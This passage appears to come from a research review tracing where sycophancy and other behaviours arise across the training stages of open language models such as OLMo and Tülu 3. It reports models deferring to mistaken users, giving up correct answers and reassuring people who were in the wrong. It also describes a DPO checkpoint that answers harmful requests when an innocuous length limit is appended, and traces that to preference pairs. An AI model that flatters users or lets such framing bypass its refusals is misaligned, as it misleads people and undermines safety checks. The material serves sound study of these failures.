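The derivation of the implied reward assumes that training reached the ideal solution, but real training stops after a few passes over a limited set of pairs. This matters less for a DPO model, because the DPO formula is the reward-model formula with $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of $r$, so training fits the implied reward directly. For a model trained with RLHF, the log-ratio is only a rough guide to the reward model's scores. The value of $\beta$ affects how strongly one answer is preferred, but not which one. With $\beta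 = 0.01$, the preference for answer A would be only 53%. For Tülu 3, a researcher would have to divide each log-ratio by the length of the answer, as its developers did. Using the base model as the reference instead of the SFT checkpoint would count everything learned in SFT as part of the reward.

### Subtracting one set of weights from another

Researchers with both sets of weights can measure how much a training stage changed the model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested whether the last stage of Tülu 3, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), made the models more likely to follow a misleading hint. It made no measurable difference at 70B. But RLVR changed the 70B weights only 1/45 as much as the 8B weights, so the result is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does to large models. A researcher with only the transcripts would not have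 known that the update was so small.

The direction of the change is harder to interpret. The layers of a language model pass information along through a running vector called the residual stream, which some matrices in each layer read from and others write to. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, compared 14 pairs of base and post-trained checkpoints, after dropping two DPO checkpoints that barely differed from earlier ones. For the matrices that read from the residual stream, they measured what share of the weight change lay in the 50 directions in which the base model's activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer) vary most. On average, this share was 2.08 times what a random change would give.

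When Ruscio and Thompson subtracted the SFT weights from the DPO weights in OLMo 2 7B, they got a value of 2.67. The value was 1.71 for the change from base to SFT and 1.70 for the change from base to DPO, which alone would suggest that DPO did nothing distinctive. SFT accounted for most of the total change in the weights, and it hid the effect of the smaller DPO update. In Tülu 3 8B, the values were 2.17 from base to SFT, 2.18 from base to DPO and 2.08 from SFT to DPO, so the subtraction revealed nothing new.

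A high value does not by itself indicate preference tuning. Ruscio and Thompson measured 3.30 over a late stretch of pretraining in Pythia-410M, a small model with published intermediate checkpoints. They also trained three copies of that model from the same point, one on ordinary text, one with SFT and one with DPO, and measured 6.91, 3.52 and 3.74 respectively. The concentration comes from training a model that is already well developed, whatever the objective. The DPO run lasted 128 steps, too few to change the model's preferences consistently. Researchers can therefore use weight differences to tell that a stage changed a model, and roughly where, but they can learn little from them about which behaviours changed.

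### Comparing what happens inside the two models

Researchers can get closer to behaviour by running both models on the same text and comparing their activations. Anthropic researchers introduced one tool for this, the crosscoder, in 2024. It is a small network that learns a shared list of features, with only a few active at a time, and uses them to reconstruct the activations of both models. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If the base model's direction is close to zero in length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model, so post-training may have created it.

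*Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It found that the usual way of training a crosscoder can make a concept look specific to the chat model when the base model also represents it. The training penalises the crosscoder for using many features, which can shrink the base model's direction for a concept to zero. Keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead removed most of these false cases. The features that remained specific to the chat model included several related to refusal, one for false information and one for personal questions. All are plausible products of post-training, but comparing a base model with a chat model can't show which stage created them.

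Gupta and colleagues moved parts of one checkpoint into another. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and looked for the attention heads responsible when a correct answer changed. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers.

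To test whether post-training had built the habit into these heads, the team copied the base model's weights for those heads into the post-trained model. The model still followed the hint about as often as before. This rules out a change in those weights as the cause, but post-training may still have changed the heads' input, which came from the post-trained layers around them.

The team then looked at the last training stage of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, where a hint raised the probability of the wrong option more after RLVR than after DPO. They ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns from the same prompts, in six middle layers only. The swap moved the hint's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, in both directions and in both series.

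Swapping other layers could have disturbed the model just as much. In Tülu 3, some random sets of layers in the first round of controls moved the effect by as much as 74%, and the main test failed a rule the team had set in advance. Those sets included a layer with one of the important heads. In a second round that avoided such layers, all 20 random sets in each series moved the effect by less than 30%. There is good evidence that the middle layers account for much of the difference, perhaps through the layer that affected the first-round controls. This evidence applies mostly to multiple-choice questions, since the same heads contributed only modestly to sycophancy in free-form answers.

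### Tracing a change to the training data

When developers publish the preference data and the checkpoint from before DPO, researchers can look for the pairs that caused a change and then test their guess by retraining. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this for OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*.

Their method starts with a prompt to which the SFT and DPO checkpoints respond differently. They feed both answers through the SFT checkpoint, average the activations over each answer and subtract one average from the other to get a vector that represents the change in behaviour. For each preference pair, they also subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one, to get a vector for the change that training on that pair would encourage. If the two vectors point in a similar direction, the pair may have contributed to the change in behaviour.

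Xiao and Aranguri found changes in the model's behavior without deciding in advance what to look for. They calculated the similarity between a random sample of user prompts and a random sample of preference pairs, then grouped the prompts and pairs with similar patterns. Some groups showed harmless changes. After DPO, the model used about six times as much bold text, and its replies to short greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34. Another group contained harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered.

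Many of these requests ended with an innocuous instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 answers to each, the SFT checkpoint almost never complied, while the DPO checkpoint complied 7.6% of the time. Without the instruction, the DPO checkpoint still refused. At 32B, the rate with the instruction was about 25%. A standard safety test that leaves out such instructions would miss the problem.

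To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the change vectors for 150 prompts that produced the behaviour. Adding this average to the activations of the SFT checkpoint made it comply 29% of the time, which suggests that the vector represented the behaviour. They then used the vector to rank all 378,341 preference pairs, for about $30 of computing. Many of the top pairs had a harmful request, a chosen answer that complied and a rejected answer that refused. In one pair, the prompt asked for an insult in medieval English, and GPT-4o, the judge, had scored the insult above the refusal.

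The team then retrained the model from the SFT checkpoint with changed data. The last column of the table comes from XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses safe requests that look dangerous.

| Change to the preference data | Harmful answers | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 72.5% | 6.8% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% | 72.0% | 8.8% |
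| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 2.9% | 72.9% | 9.2% |
| Reverse 30,000 random pairs | 5.0% | 68.5% | 10.8% |
| Reverse the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 1.7% | 68.2% | 11.2% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs cut harmful answers by 63%, far more than removing random pairs did. Reversing them, so that the refusal became the preferred answer, cut harmful answers by 78% but lowered the mathematics score. Reversing random pairs lowered the score by about as much, so the loss seems to come from reversing so many pairs. When the team removed only 3,000 pairs, simpler methods did better than the activation method. Ranking pairs by a language model's toxicity judgments of the two answers reduced the rate of harmful answers to 3.5%, compared with 5.1% for the activation method.

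The behaviour appeared between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, and it shrank when the researchers changed the preference pairs they suspected of causing it. This is stronger evidence than any comparison of transcripts could provide. It also shows how a judge's preferences can reach a model without anyone intending it.

On OLMo 3 7B, Xiao and Aranguri repeated only the search. They found a group of role-play prompts on which harmful answers rose from 39.3% at the SFT checkpoint to 70.0% after DPO. The rise is well established for those prompts, but its cause is not, because they did not retrain the model.

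Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced faults to an earlier stage of training. They first built a tool that searches for inappropriate behaviour using only a model's answers, so it works on closed models. Asked whether 5+8=13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Without Anthropic's training data, the researchers could not find out why.

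They could do so for similar faults in Tülu 3, because Ai2 has published its data. A language model wrote ten short descriptions of each prompt in the SFT data and ten of each answer. For a faulty answer, the researchers found the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions and counted which features the matching prompts shared. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a prompt used formal language, and formal language in the training data was concentrated in coding examples. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

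Another fault concerns sycophancy. Tülu 3's SFT data includes about 11,000 prompts meant to teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them reject false premises about inventions, as in a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples. Including fewer rejections or adding normal answers about real inventions made the fault rarer, and the models still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time. The fault therefore arose during SFT, where data intended to make the model less sycophantic made it contradict users who were right.

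Murray and colleagues followed three other learned habits through the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B. One was giving very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian. The later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others, but none disappeared. The researchers could not predict which habits would strengthen and which would weaken. They retrained only the SFT stage, so they haven't shown how changing the SFT data would affect a model after DPO and RLVR.

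### Repeating a stage with one thing changed

Xiao and Aranguri kept the training method the same and changed the data. Researchers can also change the method, which helps when a behaviour appears between two checkpoints and nobody knows which part of the training produced it.

In the experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers add a pattern of activations that represents a word, such as "bread", to a model while it processes a prompt, then ask whether it detects an injected thought. The score is the percentage of trials with an injection in which the model reports one, minus the percentage of trials without an injection in which it reports one. A score near zero means that the reports carry no information about whether a thought was injected.

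Ai2's SFT checkpoint for OLMo 3.1 32B scored −11.5 on detecting injected thoughts, meaning it reported them more often when there were none than when there were. The DPO checkpoint scored +9.8. Comparing the two published checkpoints shows that the ability to detect injected thoughts appeared during DPO, but not whether it came from the rejected answers, the reference model or something else about that stage.

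The researchers therefore trained new versions, mostly from the SFT checkpoint, on 5,000 of Ai2's preference pairs. To reduce computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Score |
|---|---|
| Ai2's SFT checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Ai2's DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| New DPO run | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
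| DPO with chosen and rejected assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with chosen and rejected reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT on the chosen answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO straight from the base model | +8.4 |

The effect depended on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. Training on the chosen answers alone did not help, even with an added penalty for moving away from the starting model (−15.6). Removing the reference model from DPO changed little. A different contrastive method, which pushes the gap between the two answers past a set margin, scored +14.3, so the effect is not specific to the DPO formula. The subject matter of the pairs was less important, since leaving out any one of eight categories, such as safety, mathematics or code, still gave a score of at least +8.3.

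The new run's score depended heavily on $\beta$. It was +14.4 at 0.1, +5.8 at 0.01 and −0.3 at 0.5, so a single rerun at 0.5 would have suggested that DPO had no effect. Even at the best setting, the model both reported an injection and named the right word in only 7% of trials. The new run also scored higher than Ai2's own DPO checkpoint, so a small rerun can show which parts of a method are enough to produce an effect, even if it does not reproduce the official model.

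The same approach largely failed on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The base model scored −2.7, and the finished chat model scored +38.2. The researchers ran DPO on the base model at three values of $\beta$, and the results were +4.6, +3.2 and −4.9. They suspect that Google's post-training includes stages or data that they cannot replicate.

For OLMo, the researchers had the checkpoint where Ai2 began DPO and could draw pairs from Ai2's own preference data. They had neither for Gemma, so they started from the base model and used OLMo's pairs. Skipping SFT is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, since DPO from OLMo's base model still scored +8.4. The rest could come from Google's preference data, another part of its post-training, or the small size of the new runs. Outsiders cannot test Google's data or its other training stages because Google has not released the necessary materials.

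## At which training stage does sycophancy appear?

Sycophancy is usually said to appear during preference tuning. The best-known source for this view is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found sycophancy in five leading chat assistants across four kinds of open-ended task. They also analysed preference data that Anthropic had published and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a person chose.

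RLHF can turn a slight preference of this kind into a large change in behaviour. The ideal solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reward model gives an extra 0.1 to answers that agree with the user. The odds of an agreeing answer then rise by a factor of 2.7, so a model that agreed with mistaken users 10% of the time would do so 23% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira et al., 2026) gives a formal version of this argument.

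The argument does not explain where the first 10% came from. If a model already agreed with mistaken users 60% of the time before the preference stage, raters would account for little of what the finished model does. Early measurements of base models conflicted. Perez and colleagues found agreement with users' opinions in 2022, but a year later the blogger nostalgebraist found almost none in OpenAI's base models. Published checkpoint series let researchers directly measure the rate before preference training.

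### Three benchmarks at every stage

Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy benchmarks on each stage of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B.

- **SycEval** tests whether a model drops a correct answer. The model answers 500 school mathematics questions and 500 medical ones, and GPT-5.4 mini judges the answers. For each correct answer, GPT-5.5 invents a wrong one with fabricated support. The researchers put it to the model in eight versions, ranging from a plain contradiction to a fake citation. The score is the share of these challenges after which the answer becomes wrong.
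- **The opinion test**, from Perez and colleagues, gives a short biography of a user with a stated view and asks the model which of two positions it supports. The score is the share of answers on the user's side, so 50% is neutral.
- **ELEPHANT** measures social sycophancy in replies to requests for advice, such as reassuring the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. GPT-4o scores the replies.

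| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion test | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
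| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint's score is at least 92% of the preference-tuned checkpoint's. Preference tuning raised the score in four rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mostly in place by the end of SFT and that preference tuning has a secondary and inconsistent effect.

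The 92% figure understates the effect of the later stages, because a model with no leaning towards the user would score 50% on the opinion test, not zero. Measured from that baseline, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint has 83% of the preference-tuned checkpoint's leaning, and OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint has only 68% of the final model's.

The exceptions are also on the opinion test. Tülu 3 gained 7.2 points at the DPO stage, about a third of its total rise from the base model to the finished one. Most of this came from philosophy questions, where the score barely moved during SFT (75.9 to 77.2) and then rose to 90.4 during DPO. OLMo 3 gained only 2.2 points at DPO but 11.7 at the later reinforcement-learning stage, more than half of its total rise. Nobody has explained the reinforcement-learning gain. Ai2 publishes the prompts for that stage but not the answers the model wrote, so Yang and colleagues had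 no text to examine.

ELEPHANT's combined score for OLMo 3 rose by 4.0 points at DPO, but some individual measures changed more. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the share of replies that reassured the poster rose by 13.6 points, the share that avoided direct guidance rose by 18.1, and the share that accepted the poster's framing fell by 17.2. Of these three measures, the combined score includes only reassurance.

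SycEval scores fell from the base model to the SFT checkpoint in all three series, although SmolLM3's mid-training checkpoint, which comes between the two in training, scored only 24.5%. The fall came entirely from mathematics. On medical questions, SFT raised the score from 66.1% to 86.0% in SmolLM3 and from 61.2% to 79.6% in Tülu 3, and hardly changed it in OLMo 3. Whether SFT makes models less likely to drop a correct answer therefore depends on the subject.

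Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. For each final model, they computed the average difference in activations between answers that agreed with a user's opinion and answers that did not, then measured how strongly each training example pointed in that direction. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average in SmolLM3, and neither type was consistently higher across the three series. Each model was trained on more SFT examples than preference examples, from 7 times as many in Tülu 3 to 43 times as many in SmolLM3, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every series were SFT datasets.

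This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. The highest-scoring dataset for Tülu 3 consists of mathematics word problems, such as one about a Mr Johnson taking his children to the pool, which contain no flattery. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring text tends to contain named people and words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect a cheerful tone. The average score is also the wrong measure for DPO, which learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Chosen answers did, however, score higher than rejected ones in all three series.

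### Separating influence from firmness

All three benchmarks count answers, and the number that change depends on both how strongly the user's claim affects the model and how sure the model was beforehand. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured these two factors separately. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages: Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 8B (which starts from the Llama base), OLMo 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Only Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 have separate SFT and DPO checkpoints.

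The questions are multiple-choice, so the researchers can read the probability of each letter at the point where the model is about to answer. They ask each question once on its own and again after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The *gap* is the lead of the model's own answer over the option in the claim:

$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{claimed answer}).$$

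The *push* is how much the claim reduces this lead. A *flip* occurs when the claimed option becomes the model's most probable answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original lead.

Here is a made-up example of one question before and after post-training, with the same push each time.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 60% | 96% |
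| Probability of the wrong answer that the user will suggest | 20% | 1.2% |
| Gap | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Push | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gap once the user has made the claim | −0.9 | 2.4 |
| Flip? | Yes | No |

The claim has the same effect on both models, dividing the odds in favour of the correct answer by 7.4. Someone who counted only changed answers would still conclude that post-training had made the model more independent. Even if post-training had doubled the claim's effect, from 2.0 to 4.0 in log-odds, the model would not change its answer.

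This is roughly what Yao and colleagues found with real models. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's answer over its runner-up 2 to 20 times larger, while accuracy on most of the datasets changed by only a few points. The released models flipped their answers less often than their base models did, but they were no less influenced. The larger lead would also make a wrong answer harder for a user to correct.

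#### Who makes the claim

Yao and colleagues used 40 sentences to attribute the claim to different sources, including the user, a professor, a stranger, and a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". They ranked the sentences by how much they moved each checkpoint. For ten pairs of sentences, such as the professor and the unreliable stranger, they then checked whether the same sentence had the larger effect on both a base model and its released descendant. The two models agreed in 196 of 200 comparisons. The researchers conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

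That conclusion is right about the ranking but needs qualifying on size. A control sentence that only said a letter was among the options produced between half and all of the push of the professor's statement. In base models, a statement from a professor or the user added only about 1 in log-odds to the push of a bare mention, a factor of 2.7 in the odds. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, it added between 2 and 4, a factor of 7 to 55. The models descended from Llama 3.1 stayed near the level of their base. Models discounted a source described as unreliable, which is the sensible part of weighing testimony, only after post-training.

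#### When the user objects

In a second experiment, the claim or objection came after the model had answered. The simplest objection was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers no reason or alternative answer. Yao and colleagues sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into five equal groups by the size of the gap, to compare models on answers that were about equally firm.

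The three measurable base models mostly kept their answers. They gave up at most 20% of answers in every group except Qwen 2.5's two least firm, and almost none in the firmest group. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up answers more often than its base model. The released ones gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

Sycophancy was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave way to the user more than any later checkpoint, and DPO reduced sycophancy. In OLMo 2, sycophancy increased from SFT to DPO and again in the final stage. OLMo 2 has no base measurement because the base model stopped answering with a letter after the user's second message.

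Suggesting an answer had a stronger effect than objecting. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", post-trained models switched to X on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2's post-trained checkpoints switched on all of their firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the user's view as evidence would switch less often when it was surer of its own answer. Qwen 2.5's released model did so, switching on nearly all of its loosest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

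### Do base models give way or not?

Yang and colleagues found that base models dropped correct answers after 59% to 78% of challenges, but Yao and colleagues found that base models rarely do so when a user objects. The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3's base model. It dropped correct answers after 59% of SycEval's challenges, but after no more than 20% of plain objections in any of Yao and colleagues' groups.

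Most of the difference probably comes from the prompts. Every SycEval challenge supplies a specific wrong answer, and three of the four levels add a claim to expertise, an argument or a citation. Half of the challenges also come before the question, a position in which Yao and colleagues found that base models do respond to claims. When Yao and colleagues had the user suggest an answer in the second turn, the Llama base model switched on about half of the questions no matter how firm its first answer was, close to SycEval's 59%. SycEval's prompt for base models also ends with the words "Revised Answer:", which makes a different answer the most natural continuation.

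The filters do not seem to be responsible, because they should lower the base models' scores. Yang and colleagues' score counts only challenges that followed a correct first answer. Judging by the width of their confidence intervals, the Llama base model had about half as many of these as Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint. The questions a weaker model gets right are probably easier, so it should be harder to sway on them. Base models also go off topic more often after a challenge, and those replies never counted as giving way.

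Yao and colleagues' filter could matter more. They counted a second-turn answer only if it was still a letter, which excluded OLMo 2's base model. OLMo 3's base model had the highest SycEval score, so there is no test of whether an OLMo base model keeps its answer when a user merely objects.

The remaining possibility is that judged text and answer probabilities measure different things. In SycEval, a model has to write out a new answer, and a base model that works through a mathematics problem twice may get it wrong the second time without being swayed by the user. SycEval has no neutral follow-up to measure how often this happens. Such changes can be frequent. Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3's verdicts on moral stories flipped nearly half the time after a neutral remark.

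When a model first answers a question wrong, SycEval's challenge supplies the correct answer. The Llama base model then switched to a correct answer 64.6% of the time. Random errors on a second attempt would not correct that many answers, so the model must mostly have been adopting the answer in the challenge. It adopted correct and incorrect suggestions about equally often (64.6% and 59.0%), whereas the finished Tülu 3 followed correct suggestions 76.4% of the time and incorrect ones 45.7%. By this measure, post-training made the model better at telling good corrections from bad ones, although part of the gap between the two rates may arise because models are less confident in their wrong answers.

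The two sets of results therefore fit together fairly well. Base models tend to adopt an answer that someone supplies and to keep their own when someone only expresses doubt. But neither group has run both kinds of challenge on the same checkpoints, and one result conflicts with this pattern. According to Yao and colleagues, Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time when challenged without an alternative.

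### A disagreement over claims in the prompt

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, reach a different conclusion about claims that come with the question. Their study, which is separate from the one on attention heads in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, compares base and released models from five families on seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, a distracting argument and a fake earlier answer from the assistant. They counted cases in which a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong answer the cue pointed to when it was added.

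| Family | Flips, base model | Flips, released model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely creates the susceptibility. Qwen is the exception, possibly because its developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to prepare some of its pretraining data. The study covers only the first and last checkpoints in each lineage, so it cannot show whether SFT or preference tuning was responsible.

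Yao and colleagues treat this result as compatible with theirs, but its flip counts go the opposite way. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the released versions of four of these model families flipped less often than the base models when the user suggested an answer before the question.

The two groups questioned base models differently, which may explain their different results. Both used chat templates, but Yao and colleagues also tried a plain format and began every reply with "Answer:", so that the next token should be a letter. Gupta and colleagues gave base models the same prompts as the released models and read the letter probabilities directly after the prompt. A base model that doesn't recognise this as the place to answer may favour the same letter whatever the question, and then no cue could change its answer. Yang and colleagues saw something like this when they asked models for a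 one-word verdict on the Reddit posts. SmolLM3's base model almost never sided with the poster, OLMo 3's almost always did, and neither seemed to respond to the content. The numbers are also counts of flips, so a base model that gets fewer questions right without the cue has fewer chances to flip. Until someone repeats the test with the "Answer:" prefix, the near absence of flips is weak evidence that base models are unaffected.

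Gupta and colleagues also tried to predict from a base model's activations which questions its released version would flip on, a test that does not require the base model to answer well. Their score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Since hard questions might be easy to identify anyway, they repeated the test without the cue as a control. Adding the cue raised the score by only 0.03 on average for most cues, but by 0.17 for a user's suggested answer. So base models register a user's suggestion but hardly register most other cues, which is consistent with the ranking of sources that Yao and colleagues found in them.

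### Why preference tuning raises it in one series and lowers it in another

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, report that sycophancy rises mainly at the preference stage. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers in eleven ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer on 12% of questions after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning. They did not report a rate for the OLMo 3 base model, so their result covers only the change from SFT onwards.

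Yang and colleagues tested the same two OLMo 3 checkpoints and found a rise of only 3.3 points. SycEval's challenges, which propose an answer, already got the SFT checkpoint to change its answer 60.5% of the time, so they may be poor at detecting a change in how a model handles plain disagreement. The studies agree more on the direction of the change than on its size.

| Series | Study | Change at the preference stage |
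|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Blank and colleagues | +20 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | Yang and colleagues, SycEval | +3.3 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | Yao and colleagues, plain objection | Rise |
| Tülu 3 8B | Blank and colleagues | Slight fall |
| Tülu 3 8B | Yang and colleagues, SycEval | −5.8 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | Yao and colleagues, plain objection | Fall |
| SmolLM3 3B | Yang and colleagues, SycEval | −5.4 points |

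Three groups using different prompts found that models give way to the user more after DPO in the OLMo series and less after DPO in Tülu 3. The method is much the same in both, so it can't fully explain the difference. SmolLM3, which took its preference pairs for ordinary answers from Tülu 3, also shows a decrease.

Blank and colleagues traced the rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy to the models that wrote the preference pairs. Half of the pairs for OLMo 3 7B Instruct came from delta learning, with Qwen 3 32B writing every chosen answer and Qwen 3 0.6B every rejected one. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from those written by 23 open models. Training on the delta-learning half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, higher than training on the full dataset did. Training on the GPT-judged half alone produced less than half of the rise.

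On the researchers' own test, Qwen 3 32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B. When the researchers swapped the labels, making the smaller model's answers the chosen ones, OLMo 3's rate fell to 0.6%, below the SFT checkpoint's 12%.

The implied reward in DPO suggests how this could happen. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the pairs is

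$$\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models give to an answer $y$. An answer earns more the more typical it is of the chosen model. Giving way under pressure is typical of Qwen 3 32B, so training can favour it even though the pairs are about other things.

Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 versions of OLMo 3 with pairs from different Qwen, OLMo 2 and Llama models. The log ratio of the two models' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. But larger models in their sample were usually more sycophantic, so a high ratio usually also meant a large difference in size. Some of the effect could come from other habits that large models have and small ones lack.

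The best evidence that the preference pairs matter more than the stage comes from Tülu 3. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and preference prompts but had Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B write new answers. DPO on the new pairs more than doubled the rate at which the model gave way, whereas DPO on Ai2's own pairs had slightly lowered it. GPT-4o judged the pairs for both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, but OLMo 2's rate still rose at DPO, so using a judge does not reliably prevent the problem. The models whose answers the judge chooses from probably matter too.

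Six other methods that train on preferred and rejected answers raised OLMo 3's sycophancy rate at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase, so the average sycophancy of a preference dataset, which Yang and colleagues calculated, is a poor guide to its effect.

Blank and colleagues found no examples in OLMo 3's preference data of an assistant giving in to a mistaken user. Only 4% of the pairs contain a conversation of more than one turn. A search for users correcting a fact found 11 pairs, and in these the user was typically asking for an update the assistant had missed. Xiao and Aranguri's method of ranking preference pairs by their activations had worked against harmful answers in OLMo 2, but it hardly reduced sycophancy in OLMo 3, even when the researchers removed up to 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs.

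## Is the published "before" checkpoint really from before?

The difference between two checkpoints' scores measures the effect of the training stage between them only if the earlier checkpoint had not already been exposed to what that stage teaches. Most published series don't meet this condition. Developers often include instruction-style text late in pretraining, and the web pages they collect now include text written by chatbots. Both distort comparisons that start from the base model. Many developers also use SFT answers written by preference-tuned models, which complicates even the comparison between an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it.

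### Instruction-style text in late pretraining

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write step-by-step instructions, using 7,000 tasks drawn from web pages. The model gets a goal, a list of resources and the number of steps to write. A judge model then checks the answer for critical failures, which are faults serious enough to stop a reader reaching the goal. For example, one answer about selling a share in a jointly owned apartment left out the 30 days that co-owners have to respond. The score is the percentage of answers with no critical failure. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5% of 200 answers.

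Chang and colleagues tested checkpoints from five OLMo training runs and found that much of the gain in writing instructions on request came before post-training.

| Model | End of main pretraining | After mid-training (the released base model) | Finished Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.59 | 6.39 | 5.96 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10.43 | 22.29 | 27.36 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 17.74 | 35.50 | 40.56 |
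| OLMo 3 7B | 21.59 | 24.91 | 30.23 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 31.00 | 38.31 | 43.16 |

At 1B, the released base model already has the entire gain. Someone who downloaded only the base and Instruct models would conclude that post-training did nothing for this skill, or slightly harmed it. At 32B, OLMo 2 gained 17.8 points in mid-training and 5.1 in post-training, so the same person would miss more than three-quarters of the improvement.

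The small fall at 1B is probably not real, since a second set of scores in the same paper rises across the same three checkpoints (1.02, 3.47 and 4.34). In both sets, mid-training accounts for more than half of the total gain at every size of OLMo 2.

These scores don't show which part of mid-training was responsible. OLMo 3's mix, for example, contains both instruction-style text and better text of other kinds. Developers also usually lower the learning rate (the size of each weight update) during this stage, and this annealing can improve a model by itself.

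Mid-training text might also overlap with the test, since the test's tasks came from web pages. Chang and colleagues checked this by mid-training OLMo 3 on 10 billion tokens in which chosen pages appeared up to ten times. The models nearly memorised the pages, but their scores on tasks from those pages rose by at most 3.3 points at 7B and 6.1 at 32B. Overlap could therefore explain a gain as small as OLMo 3 7B's, but is unlikely to explain the much larger gains in OLMo 2.

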